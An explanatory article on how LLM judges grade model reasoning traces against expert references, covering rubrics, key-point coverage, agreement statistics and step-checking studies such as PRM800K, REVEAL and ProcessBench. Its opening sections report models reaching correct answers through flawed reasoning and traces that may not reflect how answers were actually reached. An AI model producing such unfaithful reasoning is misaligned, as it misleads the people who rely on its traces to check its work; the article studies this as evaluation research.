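# Judging model reasoning traces against expert references: how LLM judges do it and how far they agree with experts

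## What is being compared when a judge checks a reasoning trace against a reference?

A large language model usually writes out its working before it answers a hard question. This text is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Evaluators want to know whether the working is sound as well as whether the answer is right. Experts can check the working by reading it, but this is slow. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that human grading for a set of 500 medical questions took about 62 hours on average, compared with 52 minutes for grading by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. So evaluators often give the trace to a second language model, the LLM judge, along with a text by an expert, the reference, to compare it with.

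A program that only compares final answers with an answer key can mark a solution right even when its reasoning is wrong. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) print such a solution from a small model that they had trained with rewards for correct final answers only. In the problem, a point S₀ goes through the same round of three moves six times: reflect it in the x-axis, shift it up by 2, reflect it in the y-axis. It ends at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model tried to undo the six rounds but counted each move as a whole round. After six moves it had undone only two rounds and reached S₄, which it labelled S₀. Its answer, (−7, −1), was still correct because two rounds bring any point back to where it was, so S₀, S₂, S₄ and S₆ are the same point. The trace never mentions this.

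Correct answers with invalid reasoning are common on hard problems. In ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics traces with human labels, 51.8% of the traces with a correct answer on olympiad-level problems were invalid, according to Lee and Hockenmaier's (2025) survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*. Mang and colleagues also tested stronger models from 2025 on 32 questions and found flawed reasoning behind 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These three rates probably overstate the everyday risk, because the small model had only reached correct answers to those 32 questions through bad reasoning.

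Luck is only part of the explanation. Mang and colleagues also made the small model answer without any working and checked its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark, and for 83% of problems where the model's trace had jumped to the right result without justification. They suspect that the model had memorised many of these answers in training, though they call the link correlational. If they are right, some traces have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

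Scoring answers and scoring reasoning can rank models differently. Among the twelve models that Zhou and colleagues compared, OpenAI's o3 answered the most questions correctly (69.2%), while MedGemma-27B, a much smaller medical model, answered 38.4% correctly. But MedGemma ranked first when medical experts graded the reasoning. The rankings differ partly because models sometimes reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, and sometimes reason well most of the way and then pick the wrong option.

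### The trace, the judge and the reference

Lee and Hockenmaier divide an episode of reasoning into a query, a trace and an answer. The query is everything the model receives, including any documents that come with the question. Many methods then split the trace into steps at each sentence or blank line, or ask another model to split it. Steps have no standard size, so a step may be a line of algebra in one study and a paragraph in another. The trace is only text, and comparing it with an expert's solution cannot show whether it reflects the process inside the model.

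An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's output. A reference-free judge receives the question and the trace, and a reference-based judge also receives a reference. Prompting is far more common than training. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 healthcare studies and found prompt engineering in 132 of them and fine-tuning (further training for the judging task) in 10. The most common judge was GPT-4o, released in May 2024, which was used in 34 studies. Much of the published evidence on judges therefore concerns models that are now old.

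References come in several forms, which the reflection problem can illustrate. A reference answer is just (−7, −1). A reference solution also gives the working: one round sends (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), a second round sends that back to (x, y), and six is even, so the point ends where it began. An evaluator can break this solution into key points, each a single step, fact or issue that a good trace should contain. Here the key points would be the formula for one round, the fact that two rounds cancel, and the fact that six is even. The medical references of Zhou and colleagues have this form. Physicians wrote separate reasoning steps for each question, and the judge checks each step against the whole trace.

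A rubric is a list of criteria that the judge grades separately, sometimes with weights. A marking scheme is a rubric that assigns points to the parts of a solution. Teachers also use holistic rubrics, which give one overall score. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric-based grading, uses analytic rubrics, which score each criterion separately. In many recent benchmarks, every criterion is a yes-or-no question. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the judge then doesn't have to calibrate a numeric scale.

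Rubrics don't have to be written by experts. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) describes a method that extracts them automatically from court judgments. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write theirs, with instructions to accept any valid method and avoid method-specific criteria, because a worked solution records only one of the ways to solve a problem. Their example rubric, for a proof that four given points form a square, has ten points: one for stating a strategy, six for calculating the properties that the strategy needs and three for drawing the conclusion. A student may use sides, angles or diagonals.

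### A right answer, right steps, or the expert's steps

To check whether a trace's final answer is right, a judge compares it with the reference answer and can ignore the rest of the trace.

The evaluator may instead want to know whether each step is right. Lee and Hockenmaier list the usual forms of this task: the judge passes or fails the whole trace, finds the first wrong step, or checks each step given the ones before it. The data come from step-labelling studies, in which people mark the steps of a trace as right or wrong. A reference may help the judge but is not required.

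The evaluator may instead ask whether the trace contains the key points of the expert's reasoning. The judge looks for each point in the trace, and the coverage score is the share it finds.

A trace can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose a second model solves the reflection problem by undoing all six rounds, eighteen moves in total, and gets every step and the answer right. It never writes down a formula for the round or notices that two rounds cancel, so a strict judge finds none of the three key points and gives it a coverage score of zero, the same as the trace that was right by accident. A third trace could contain all three key points plus a false statement and still get a perfect coverage score. The problem can be serious in mathematics, where one theorem may have several unrelated proofs. It is probably smaller where any competent answer has to raise the key points,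 such as the disputed issues in a lawsuit.

The main argument for using a reference is that judging reasoning without one is hard. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that judging reasoning typically takes more ability than judging an answer, since the judge has to verify many intermediate steps, and that a model unable to tell whether an answer is correct is unlikely to assess the reasoning reliably. A reference supplies some of the missing knowledge, so the judge only has to compare two texts rather than solve the problem. Mang and colleagues make the same argument for rubrics. Their small rubric-based judge detected flawed solutions better than a small model given only a list of typical errors, but it had also learned from scores that Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned, and they concede that they cannot separate the effect of the rubrics from that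 of the scores.

### Four criteria for a trace

Lee and Hockenmaier sort the many terms used for judging reasoning steps into four criteria. Groundedness means that a step is faithful to the query, using the numbers in the question and the facts in the documents. Validity means that a step contains no errors. Its calculations must be correct, and it must follow from earlier steps or at least not contradict them. Coherence means that earlier steps have supplied what a step needs. For example, "next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing before it explains the 42. Utility means that a step helps reach the correct answer.

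Comparing a trace with a reference tests utility most directly, but only in one of its two senses. Utility can mean progress along a known correct solution, which a coverage score approximately measures. It can also mean the probability of reaching the correct answer from a given step, which researchers can estimate with only the answer key. Even a bad trace can score well in this second sense if it tends to lead to the correct answer.

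A reference helps only partly with the other criteria. A judge can use it to catch an invalid step if the step contradicts something the expert wrote, but most expert solutions are short and don't address the errors a model might make. A judge can use it to catch an ungrounded step if the expert restated the relevant fact; otherwise the judge has to go back to the query. Coherence is the hardest criterion to define, because people disagree about which steps a writer may leave out. Lee and Hockenmaier mention the sentence "A part of something is present in that something", which the annotators of one dataset marked as a necessary step and those of another did not. Experts who write key points must also decide which steps are too obvious to list.

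A judge that does well on one criterion won't necessarily do well on another either. When Lee and Hockenmaier compared published results, models that were good at spotting invalid steps were also good at spotting incoherent ones, but scores for validity and groundedness were only weakly correlated. Testing a judge on finding key points therefore doesn't establish whether it can find errors.

### How to measure agreement with experts

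Researchers test a judge by having experts grade some of the same traces and comparing the two sets of grades. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which judge and expert give the same label. It can be misleading because two raters who both use the same label most of the time will often agree by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label, then

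κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose that an expert and a judge each label 100 traces as sound or unsound, with this result:

| | Expert: sound | Expert: unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: sound | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Judge: unsound | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They both call 82 of the 100 traces sound and 2 unsound, so raw agreement is 84%. Each calls 90% of the traces sound. If they assigned labels randomly at that rate, they would both say "sound" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of traces and both say "unsound" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11.

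Kappa is low here because, as the table shows, the judge caught only two of the ten traces the expert rejected. A judge that called every trace sound without reading any would reach 90% raw agreement, higher than this judge's 84%, but its kappa would be 0. The same 84% would be much stronger evidence of agreement if half the traces were unsound. With 42 agreements on each label and the 16 disagreements split evenly, kappa would be 0.68.

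Some statisticians think kappa overcorrects for chance agreement. It can be close to zero even when two raters agree on nearly everything, if nearly everything deserves the same label. This is called the kappa paradox. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of LLM judges with deliberately lopsided test sets, leaves kappa out for this reason. It reports raw agreement along with PABAK, which sets chance agreement at one half when there are two labels, and Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the table above, PABAK is 0.68 and AC1 is 0.80. Both are calculated correctly, but if the judge is meant to catch bad reasoning, the kappa of 0.11 describes it better, and the counts in the table describe it better than any coefficient.

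Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, also warn that kappa depends so much on the mix of cases that values from different studies should be compared only in broad terms. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, some released as late as March 2026, on choosing the better of two responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 95.6% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.90 on one benchmark, and 84.9% and 0.51 on another. Part of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on the second benchmark arises because the raw figure leaves out cases that the human raters called a tie.

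Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa but allows any number of raters, missing grades and ordered scales. It equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. On a scale from 0 to 4, it can count a three-point gap as worse than a one-point gap. For the table above, alpha is 0.12, almost the same as kappa. *Operating characteristics of agreement metrics in AI-based scoring* (Yandi, 2026) uses 0.67 as the conventional minimum for ordered scores.

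Other studies treat the expert's labels as the truth and measure how well the judge detects a given label. Precision is the share of the cases the judge flags that are correct, and recall is the share of the real cases that it finds. In the table, the judge flags ten traces as unsound and is right about two, so precision is 0.20. The expert also labels ten traces unsound, and the judge finds two of them, so recall is 0.20. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is also 0.20 here. For the label "sound", F1 is 0.91. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all labels, here 0.56, and gives the rare label as much weight as the common one. The label an F1 refers to matters, because a judge can have a high F1 for key points that are present and a low one for those that are missing.

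*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for choosing a judge by detection measures, because kappa and alpha show only whether two raters are consistent, and a correction for chance is irrelevant once the truth is known. That argument holds for a final answer in arithmetic, but it is less clear that anyone knows the truth about reasoning. Zhou and colleagues, for example, had two physicians annotate each question and needed a third when the two disagreed.

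When the grades are numbers, such as coverage scores, studies usually report a correlation. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's compare only their order. Yandi notes that correlations do not detect a consistent shift. If a judge scores every trace 0.2 higher than the expert did, the correlation is still 1, but the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between the two scores, is 0.2. Mean absolute error can also mislead, because when the experts' scores all lie close together, a judge that gives every trace the same middling score will have a small error even though it cannot tell good reasoning from bad.

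## What did Lightman et al. and Jacovi et al. show about checking reasoning steps?

Researchers who have an LLM judge compare a trace with an expert reference often cite two older papers in support. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman et al. (2023) trained a model to check solutions to mathematics problems one step at a time. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi et al. (2024) published a dataset for testing how well models check the steps of answers to general-knowledge questions. Both papers are about step-level verification, which doesn't need a reference, and neither tests a judge that compares a trace with an expert's reasoning.

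### Training a model to check steps

A reward model is trained to score another model's outputs. Developers use the scores to choose the best of several outputs or to train the other model further. Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, compared two ways of training a reward model for mathematics. Under outcome supervision, the reward model learns from whether each solution's final answer is correct, which a program can check. Under process supervision, it learns from a label on each step, which a person normally has to provide. A reward model trained on step labels is called a process reward model, or PRM.

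Outcome supervision shows that a solution went wrong but not where, and it rewards solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps. But an earlier study of grade-school mathematics found that outcome and process supervision led to similar results. Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a more capable model (GPT-4), far more labels and the harder problems of the MATH dataset.

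The labellers in Lightman et al. read solutions written by a version of GPT-4 and marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct, reasonable and makes progress. A neutral step is acceptable but makes no progress, or is technically valid but a poor or slightly misleading idea. Any other step is negative. In one problem, the task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and has a denominator 7 less than 3 times the numerator. Calling the numerator x and writing the denominator as 3x − 7 is a positive step. Remarking that 2/5 is 0.4 would probably be neutral. Concluding from 5x = 6x − 14 that x is 7 would be negative, because x is 14.

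For most of the data, labellers stopped at the first negative step, which kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple. Both methods indicate to the reward model that every step of a correct solution is correct and that an incorrect solution contains a mistake. Process supervision adds only the mistake's location. Stopping there also kept the work manageable, since anyone who judges a solution without an answer key has to look for the first mistake anyway.

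The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but that their current best PRM had scored highly, because labels on those would improve it the most. They estimate that this made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient as labels on randomly chosen solutions. Because of this selection, only about 14% of the labelled solutions were correct, and the data contain few cases where bad reasoning led to a right answer.

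The trained PRM estimates, for each step, the probability that the step is correct. The score of the whole solution is the product of these probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. If one of the ten drops to 0.10, the score falls to 0.08, so one doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. Multiplying the step scores also slightly penalises longer solutions, since thirty steps at 0.98 give 0.55. Neutral steps count as correct in this score.

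To test the PRM, Lightman and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems kept out of the training data. The PRM picked the highest-scoring solution to each problem, and a program checked its final answer, which was right for 78.2% of the problems. Scoring solutions by their lowest step probability instead of the product of the step probabilities gave 77.6%. The PRM also beat an outcome-supervised reward model and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions per problem. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM reached 72.9%, the outcome-supervised model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

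The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, which could have affected the comparison. Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM replaced the human labellers and all the reward models were trained on the same solutions. Process supervision again did clearly better.

The 78.2% is the share of problems for which the chosen solution had the right final answer. A PRM could pick a solution with the right answer while misjudging some of its steps, so the figure does not measure how often the PRM agreed with people about individual steps. Lightman and colleagues also print some mistakes that the PRM missed. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents.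 The solution counted five favourable outcomes, one per colour, but there are ten, because Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour he received and he can return either.

Before the main phase of labelling for the paper, each candidate labelled 30 test questions on which the researchers had already marked the wrong steps. Only candidates who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time could continue. This 75% threshold doesn't measure how well a model agrees with experts.

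Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, according to an appendix. Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing labellers towards one way of solving a problem. For instance, a labeller with the shorter reference solution to the reflection problem might mark down the correct eighteen-move solution. The researchers provided the final answer because it can help labellers notice their own misunderstandings. The PRM's only inputs were the problem and the solution it was scoring.

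### Labelling facts and logic separately

Jacovi and colleagues built REVEAL, a dataset of labelled step-by-step answers from three language models that are now long out of date. The questions require both facts and inference. Some require combining two facts, some are about whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and some call for an estimate, such as how much water a school uses in a week.

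Annotators first decided whether a step was relevant to the question, then what type it was. An attribution step states a fact that needs a source, a logical step draws an inference, and some steps do both. For each attribution step, annotators read up to three Wikipedia passages and marked whether a passage fully supported the step, partly supported it, contradicted it or did none of these. For each logical step, they decided whether it followed from the question and the earlier steps, assuming all the stated facts were true.

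Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a trace about whether California or Texas has more people. The trace gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The conclusion is logically correct because it follows from the two numbers, but the trace fails on attribution because the number for Texas is wrong.

The main set in Jacovi et al. has 1,002 traces with 3,360 steps. Five annotators labelled nearly every item, and each wrote a justification. They often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic, well below the conventional minimum of 0.67. Jacovi et al. set aside 18% of all traces because at least one step had no label that three of the five annotators agreed on. Scores on the main set therefore leave out the traces that were hardest to judge, and the low agreement among annotators limits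 how much a judge's agreement with them can show.

Some disagreements were about how much an annotator may take for granted, such as whether a step could rely on the unstated fact that a civil war takes place within one country. Among the disputed logical steps, the most common difficulty was a calculation or unit conversion.

Only 200 of the 1,002 traces were fully correct. Of all the traces, 77.3% had at least one step that the passages did not fully support, and 18.5% had a logical error. Unsupported steps were not necessarily false, since Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 of them and found that 21 were true. Usually the passages were relevant but did not show whether the step was true without further knowledge or reasoning.

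They then tested language models as judges of whole traces in two ways. In the first, the model read the question, trace and passages and gave one overall verdict. In the second, it judged each step separately, and the trace failed if any step failed. The table gives the macro-F1 of these verdicts.

| Judge | One overall verdict | Combined step verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2-20B | 41.5 | 54.4 |
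| Flan-PaLM-540B | 39.4 | 58.1 |
| GPT-3 | 35.6 | 71.9 |
| PaLM 2 | 61.9 | 76.4 |

Combining step verdicts worked better than using overall verdicts for all four models. The overall verdicts were poor. About 80% of the traces were incorrect, so a judge that rejected every trace would have a macro-F1 of about 44, which is higher than three of the four models scored with overall verdicts. Even with combined step verdicts, PaLM 2 had an F1 of only 65.2 for correct traces.

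The comparison somewhat favours the combined verdicts because they use the same rule that converts human step labels into a label for the whole trace, under which one unsupported or illogical step makes the trace incorrect. A model giving one overall verdict had to infer from a few examples how strict to be. Part of the 14.5-point gain for PaLM 2 may therefore come from the built-in rule rather than from examining the steps more carefully.

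### Why neither paper validates reference-based judges

Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions from their labellers. Jacovi and colleagues had reference solutions for three of their four question sources and used them to write the worked examples in their prompts to the models. But Jacovi and colleagues' annotators judged the traces from the question and the Wikipedia passages. A passage can confirm a fact, but it doesn't show how an expert would get from the facts to the answer.

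The papers are good evidence for checking reasoning step by step. They show that step labels can train a better reward model than final answers can, and that older language models judged traces better one step at a time. They contain no evidence on whether an LLM judge can tell if a trace includes an expert's key points, or whether its coverage scores match an expert's. Citing them for that relies on an analogy between checking steps and checking coverage, which are different tasks.

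### Is a trace correct if every step is correct?

Jacovi and colleagues count a trace as correct when all its steps are correct, and the product score of Lightman and colleagues is based on the same idea. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, looked for exceptions. One of their questions is which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote that *Moonstruck* was directed by Norman Jewison, born in 1926, that *Please Give* was directed by Nicole Holofcener, born in 1960, and that Jewison was born before Holofcener. All of this is correct and supported by the documents it had received, but it then gave the wrong answer, *Please Give*.

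Chu and colleagues call a trace locally sound if the documents and the earlier steps support every step. They call a response globally sufficient if the trace addresses the question and establishes the answer the model gives. Three open models answered 866 questions each, with all the necessary documents provided. Two annotators labelled each of the 2,598 responses, and a third person resolved disagreements. Of the 313 responses that were globally insufficient, 145 (46.3%) were locally sound. In 69 of these, the trace established the right answer but the model gave another one, as in the film example. In 51, the trace addressed something other than the question. In the remaining 25, the trace stopped before establishing the right answer.

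Automatic checkers that compare claims with documents missed most of these failures. Chu and colleagues set three such checkers to flag at most 5% of the good traces, and the best of them then caught 11.0% of the 145 responses, compared with 40.8% of the responses that contained an unsupported step. Judges with a narrower task did better. A judge that checked only whether the trace pursued the right target caught 66.7% of the traces that had gone off target, and one that checked only whether the trace led to the stated answer caught 56.5% of the mismatched answers.

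The rule has exceptions, but they are less damaging than the 46.3% makes them seem, because the 145 responses are 7.0% of all locally sound ones and all came from fairly small models. The result also depends on what counts as a step. In REVEAL, the last step of each trace contains the final answer, so "the answer is *Please Give*" would count as a logical error and the trace would fail. Traces that answer a different question are a harder case for REVEAL's rule, because irrelevant steps do not make a trace incorrect.

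In data like these, checking the final answer as well as the steps would catch most such failures, because the final answer was wrong in 132 of the 145 responses. In the other 13, every step was sound and the answer was right, but the trace still did not justify it. The failures that step checking misses matter more for proofs and open-ended questions, which have no short answer to check.

Lightman and colleagues ran into a related problem while collecting their data. In an early phase, labellers built solutions by choosing among suggested next steps. Some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made hardly any progress towards an answer.

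### How well can models check steps without a reference?

Research on step checking has continued, mostly in mathematics. The most widely used test is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level. The judge receives a problem and a solution, but no reference, and has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none.

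The usual score on ProcessBench is called F1, but *balanced F1* is a clearer name because it differs from the F1 defined earlier. It is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty solutions in which the judge correctly locates the error and the share of sound solutions that it passes. A judge that passes every solution scores zero because it locates no errors.

Unlike Lightman and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators reference solutions. The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics but hesitated over olympiad problems they weren't sure how to solve. Zheng and colleagues still instructed them to check the model's solution step by step. Even with the references, they discarded about 30% of the model solutions because no three of up to five annotators agreed on a label.

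In late 2024 the best judge was o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a balanced F1 of 87.9, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o. A small PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored 56.5, while the best of the other PRMs they tested scored 42.1. Some of those other PRMs had learned from automatic labels, which rate a step by how often a model reaches the right answer from it and can therefore mark a wrong step as correct.

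PRMs have improved since then. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, report a balanced F1 of 75.8 for a PRM with 14 billion parameters, though o1-mini's 87.9 is still the highest score in their comparison. They argue that most PRMs are limited by judging each step without seeing what comes after it. Current models often try an approach that fails and then correct it, and a PRM that sees only the earlier steps can mistake the failed attempt for the first error. Showing their model the later steps reduced the share of cases in which it flagged the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%.

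High scores on ProcessBench do not carry over to harder material. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems, most of which have no short final answer. Experts labelled all 1,860 steps. At finding the first error, a PRM with 72 billion parameters fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The weaker judges failed because they accepted almost every step. The models in REVEAL had the same tendency with logical steps.

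GPT-5 was the best judge on Hard2Verify, scoring 85.8 at labelling every step and 69.7 at naming the first error. When Pandit and colleagues took the first error from its step labels instead of asking for it directly, its first-error score rose to 75.7. This fits Jacovi and colleagues' finding that checking steps one by one helps, although several weaker models did worse that way.

The annotators for Hard2Verify also had official solutions. So on both benchmarks, the annotators worked from a reference that the model judges did not have. The annotators' labels, which define the right answer, may partly reflect what the reference contained. A model without the reference also has to solve more of the problem itself.

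The two benchmarks also differ in what counts as an error. On Hard2Verify, a step fails if it isn't sufficiently justified or if it depends on an earlier mistake. *LeanPRM* (2026) points out that on ProcessBench a missing justification counts as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. A judge tuned to one standard may therefore score worse on the other. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), a prompt that raised ProcessBench scores for every model tested did not help Qwen3-8B on Hard2Verify.

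Newer models find more errors, at least in competition problems. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each Hard2Verify solution and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. This caught about 90% of the wrong steps but also raised more false alarms. The same procedure did worse on research papers, missing about 40% of the known errors in 100 mathematics papers that their authors had later corrected.

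Barkallah and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on 16 research-level proofs by AI systems, in which referees had identified 24 errors. In a single run, the model found 54% of the errors, and 76% of its objections matched an error the referees had raised. When it first rewrote the proof into small modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and then checked each module separately, it found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its objections matched. With so few proofs, the increase from 54% to 66% is only about three errors.

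Judges can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 had a balanced F1 of 76.0 at deciding whether a proof was valid. When it also had to match the experts on where the error was and why it was wrong, its score fell to 64.9. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached 65.1. Checking only their verdicts would overrate these judges, much as checking only final answers overrates the models that write the traces.

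There is less evidence from other fields. *LSR-Ben* (2026) applies the same kind of test to science and logic problems, and *AgentProcessBench* (2026) applies it to agents that use software tools, where a step may be an action or an inference.

Stricter checking also leads judges to reject good work. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, compared two ways of checking 21 research-level proofs that experts had already assessed. A model that read each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. A model that had to write out the justification for every step caught all 10, but failed to accept 3 of the 11 valid proofs. One of these relied on a property that specialists in the field assume without stating, and the model missed this convention and treated the unstated assumption as a gap. A reference solution would help here only if the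 expert who wrote it had stated the assumption.

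## How does a judge turn an expert reference into a verdict?

Most published systems ask the judge to use one or more of four procedures: matching the final answer, comparing the whole trace with a reference solution, looking for each key point separately, and grading by a rubric or marking scheme. The same trace can pass under one procedure and fail under another.

### Matching the final answer

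The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and decides whether the two answers agree. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes this as

v = LLM(q, r, c),

where q is the question, r the reference answer, c the candidate answer and v the verdict. The model's score is the share of questions it gets right.

Sometimes a simple program can compare a response with the reference. It can extract whatever follows "The answer is" and check it against the key, or use algebra software to test whether two formulas are equivalent. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, point out that evaluators have to rewrite such rules for every task, and that the rules fail when a model words its answer unexpectedly. An LLM judge handles unexpected wording better but makes other mistakes. For example, it should normally accept a formula equivalent to the reference,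 but it may wrongly do so when the question was to simplify that formula. If the reference lists several acceptable answers, a response needs to give only one of them.

Liu and colleagues use three labels: correct, incorrect and invalid. The invalid label covers responses that break off or repeat themselves, refusals to answer, and questions that are ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. With only two labels, the model would be marked wrong for a mistake in the key.

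For multiple-choice questions, a simple program may be a better judge than an LLM. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) found that its LLM judge accepted too many wrong choices, so the study instead used a program to extract the chosen letter and compare it with the key. Extraction failed for 1.5% of the 345,600 responses, which the study scored as incorrect.

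LLM judges do well when the answer is short and has one correct value. On 150 answers to questions about long documents, every judge in *DocScope* (2026) matched the human label more than 96% of the time. The task is harder when several answers are acceptable, as with treatment plans, because the same disease can often be treated in more than one way. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to compare models' diagnoses and treatment plans with those in published case reports. Manual checks of sampled cases found that GPT-4o judged about 96% of the diagnoses correctly but only 84% of the treatment plans, even though it could consult web search results for the treatments.

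### Comparing the whole trace with a reference solution

A judge can grade the whole trace at once, using the question and the expert's worked solution. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, does roughly this. German law students learn to write solutions in a fixed form: they pose the legal question, define the legal terms, apply them to the facts and state the result. The judge scores the model's solution on each of these parts and a few others. The scores add up to at most 100 points, with 50 needed to pass, and convert to the 18-point scale of German law exams. Because the criteria follow this general form, the judge has to work out from the reference solution what a particular case requires.

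The instructions also have to cover abandoned attempts. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) includes a prompt for grading olympiad proofs with 7, 6, 1 or 0 points. It tells the judge to give full marks to a complete and correct solution even if the text contains wrong attempts that the model later dropped.

A judge that reads everything at once can consider false statements, gaps and poor ordering as well as missing steps. But a score of 6 out of 10 doesn't show what was missing. The judge also has to decide for itself which parts of the reference are essential, and different judges may decide differently. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, judge models agreed with one another less when they gave a single score from 0 to 10 than when they assessed each legal issue separately, even though the single-score prompt included the full court judgment.

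### Checking each key point against the whole trace

Zhou and colleagues used this procedure for their medical questions. The judge receives the question, the whole trace and one expert step, and answers yes or no: does the trace adequately support this step? It does the same for every expert step, and the coverage score is

score = (expert steps the judge finds supported) / (all expert steps).

A model's overall score is the average over all questions, so a question with three expert steps counts as much as one with ten.

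The judge can compare each expert step with the entire trace instead of pairing it with the most similar step. This avoids mismatches that arise because models and experts rarely divide their reasoning in the same way. An expert may write "the low ferritin confirms iron deficiency" as one step, while a model may give the ferritin value in its second sentence, the normal range in its fifth and the conclusion in its ninth. No single sentence matches the expert's step, but the three together contain it. Conversely, one dense sentence in the trace may cover three expert steps.

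Reading the whole trace also lets the judge notice when the model later retracts a point, though the judge may still miss it. Zhou and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4o-mini gave credit for a line of reasoning that had been tried and then rejected in the trace. The procedure can't detect bad order, since a trace that makes all the right points in a muddled sequence still gets full coverage.

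The reference also sets how many steps the judge looks for. Zhou and colleagues tried a judge without the expert steps. It had to estimate how many steps the question needed and then count how many of them the trace contained, so it determined both numbers in the fraction.

Researchers who evaluate search systems have used a similar method since 2003, at first with people doing the matching. They call a key point a "nugget". *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) describes an automated version for TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST. GPT-4o receives a query, an answer and up to ten nuggets at a time, and labels each nugget supported, partly supported or not supported. Each nugget is also classed as "vital", meaning that a good answer must contain it, or "okay". The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results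 for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) also gives a more lenient score, in which partial support earns half a point.

The choice between these scores matters because people and LLM judges use the middle label differently. NIST's assessors called only 3.5% to 6.6% of nuggets partly supported. GPT-4o used the label more often, apparently for some nuggets that the assessors would have called fully supported, though the prompt may have caused this. Under the strict rule, an answer loses a full point for each of those nuggets.

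### Grading by a rubric or marking scheme

A list of key points is a simple rubric in which every point counts equally and none can lower the score. Other rubrics add weights, deductions and caps.

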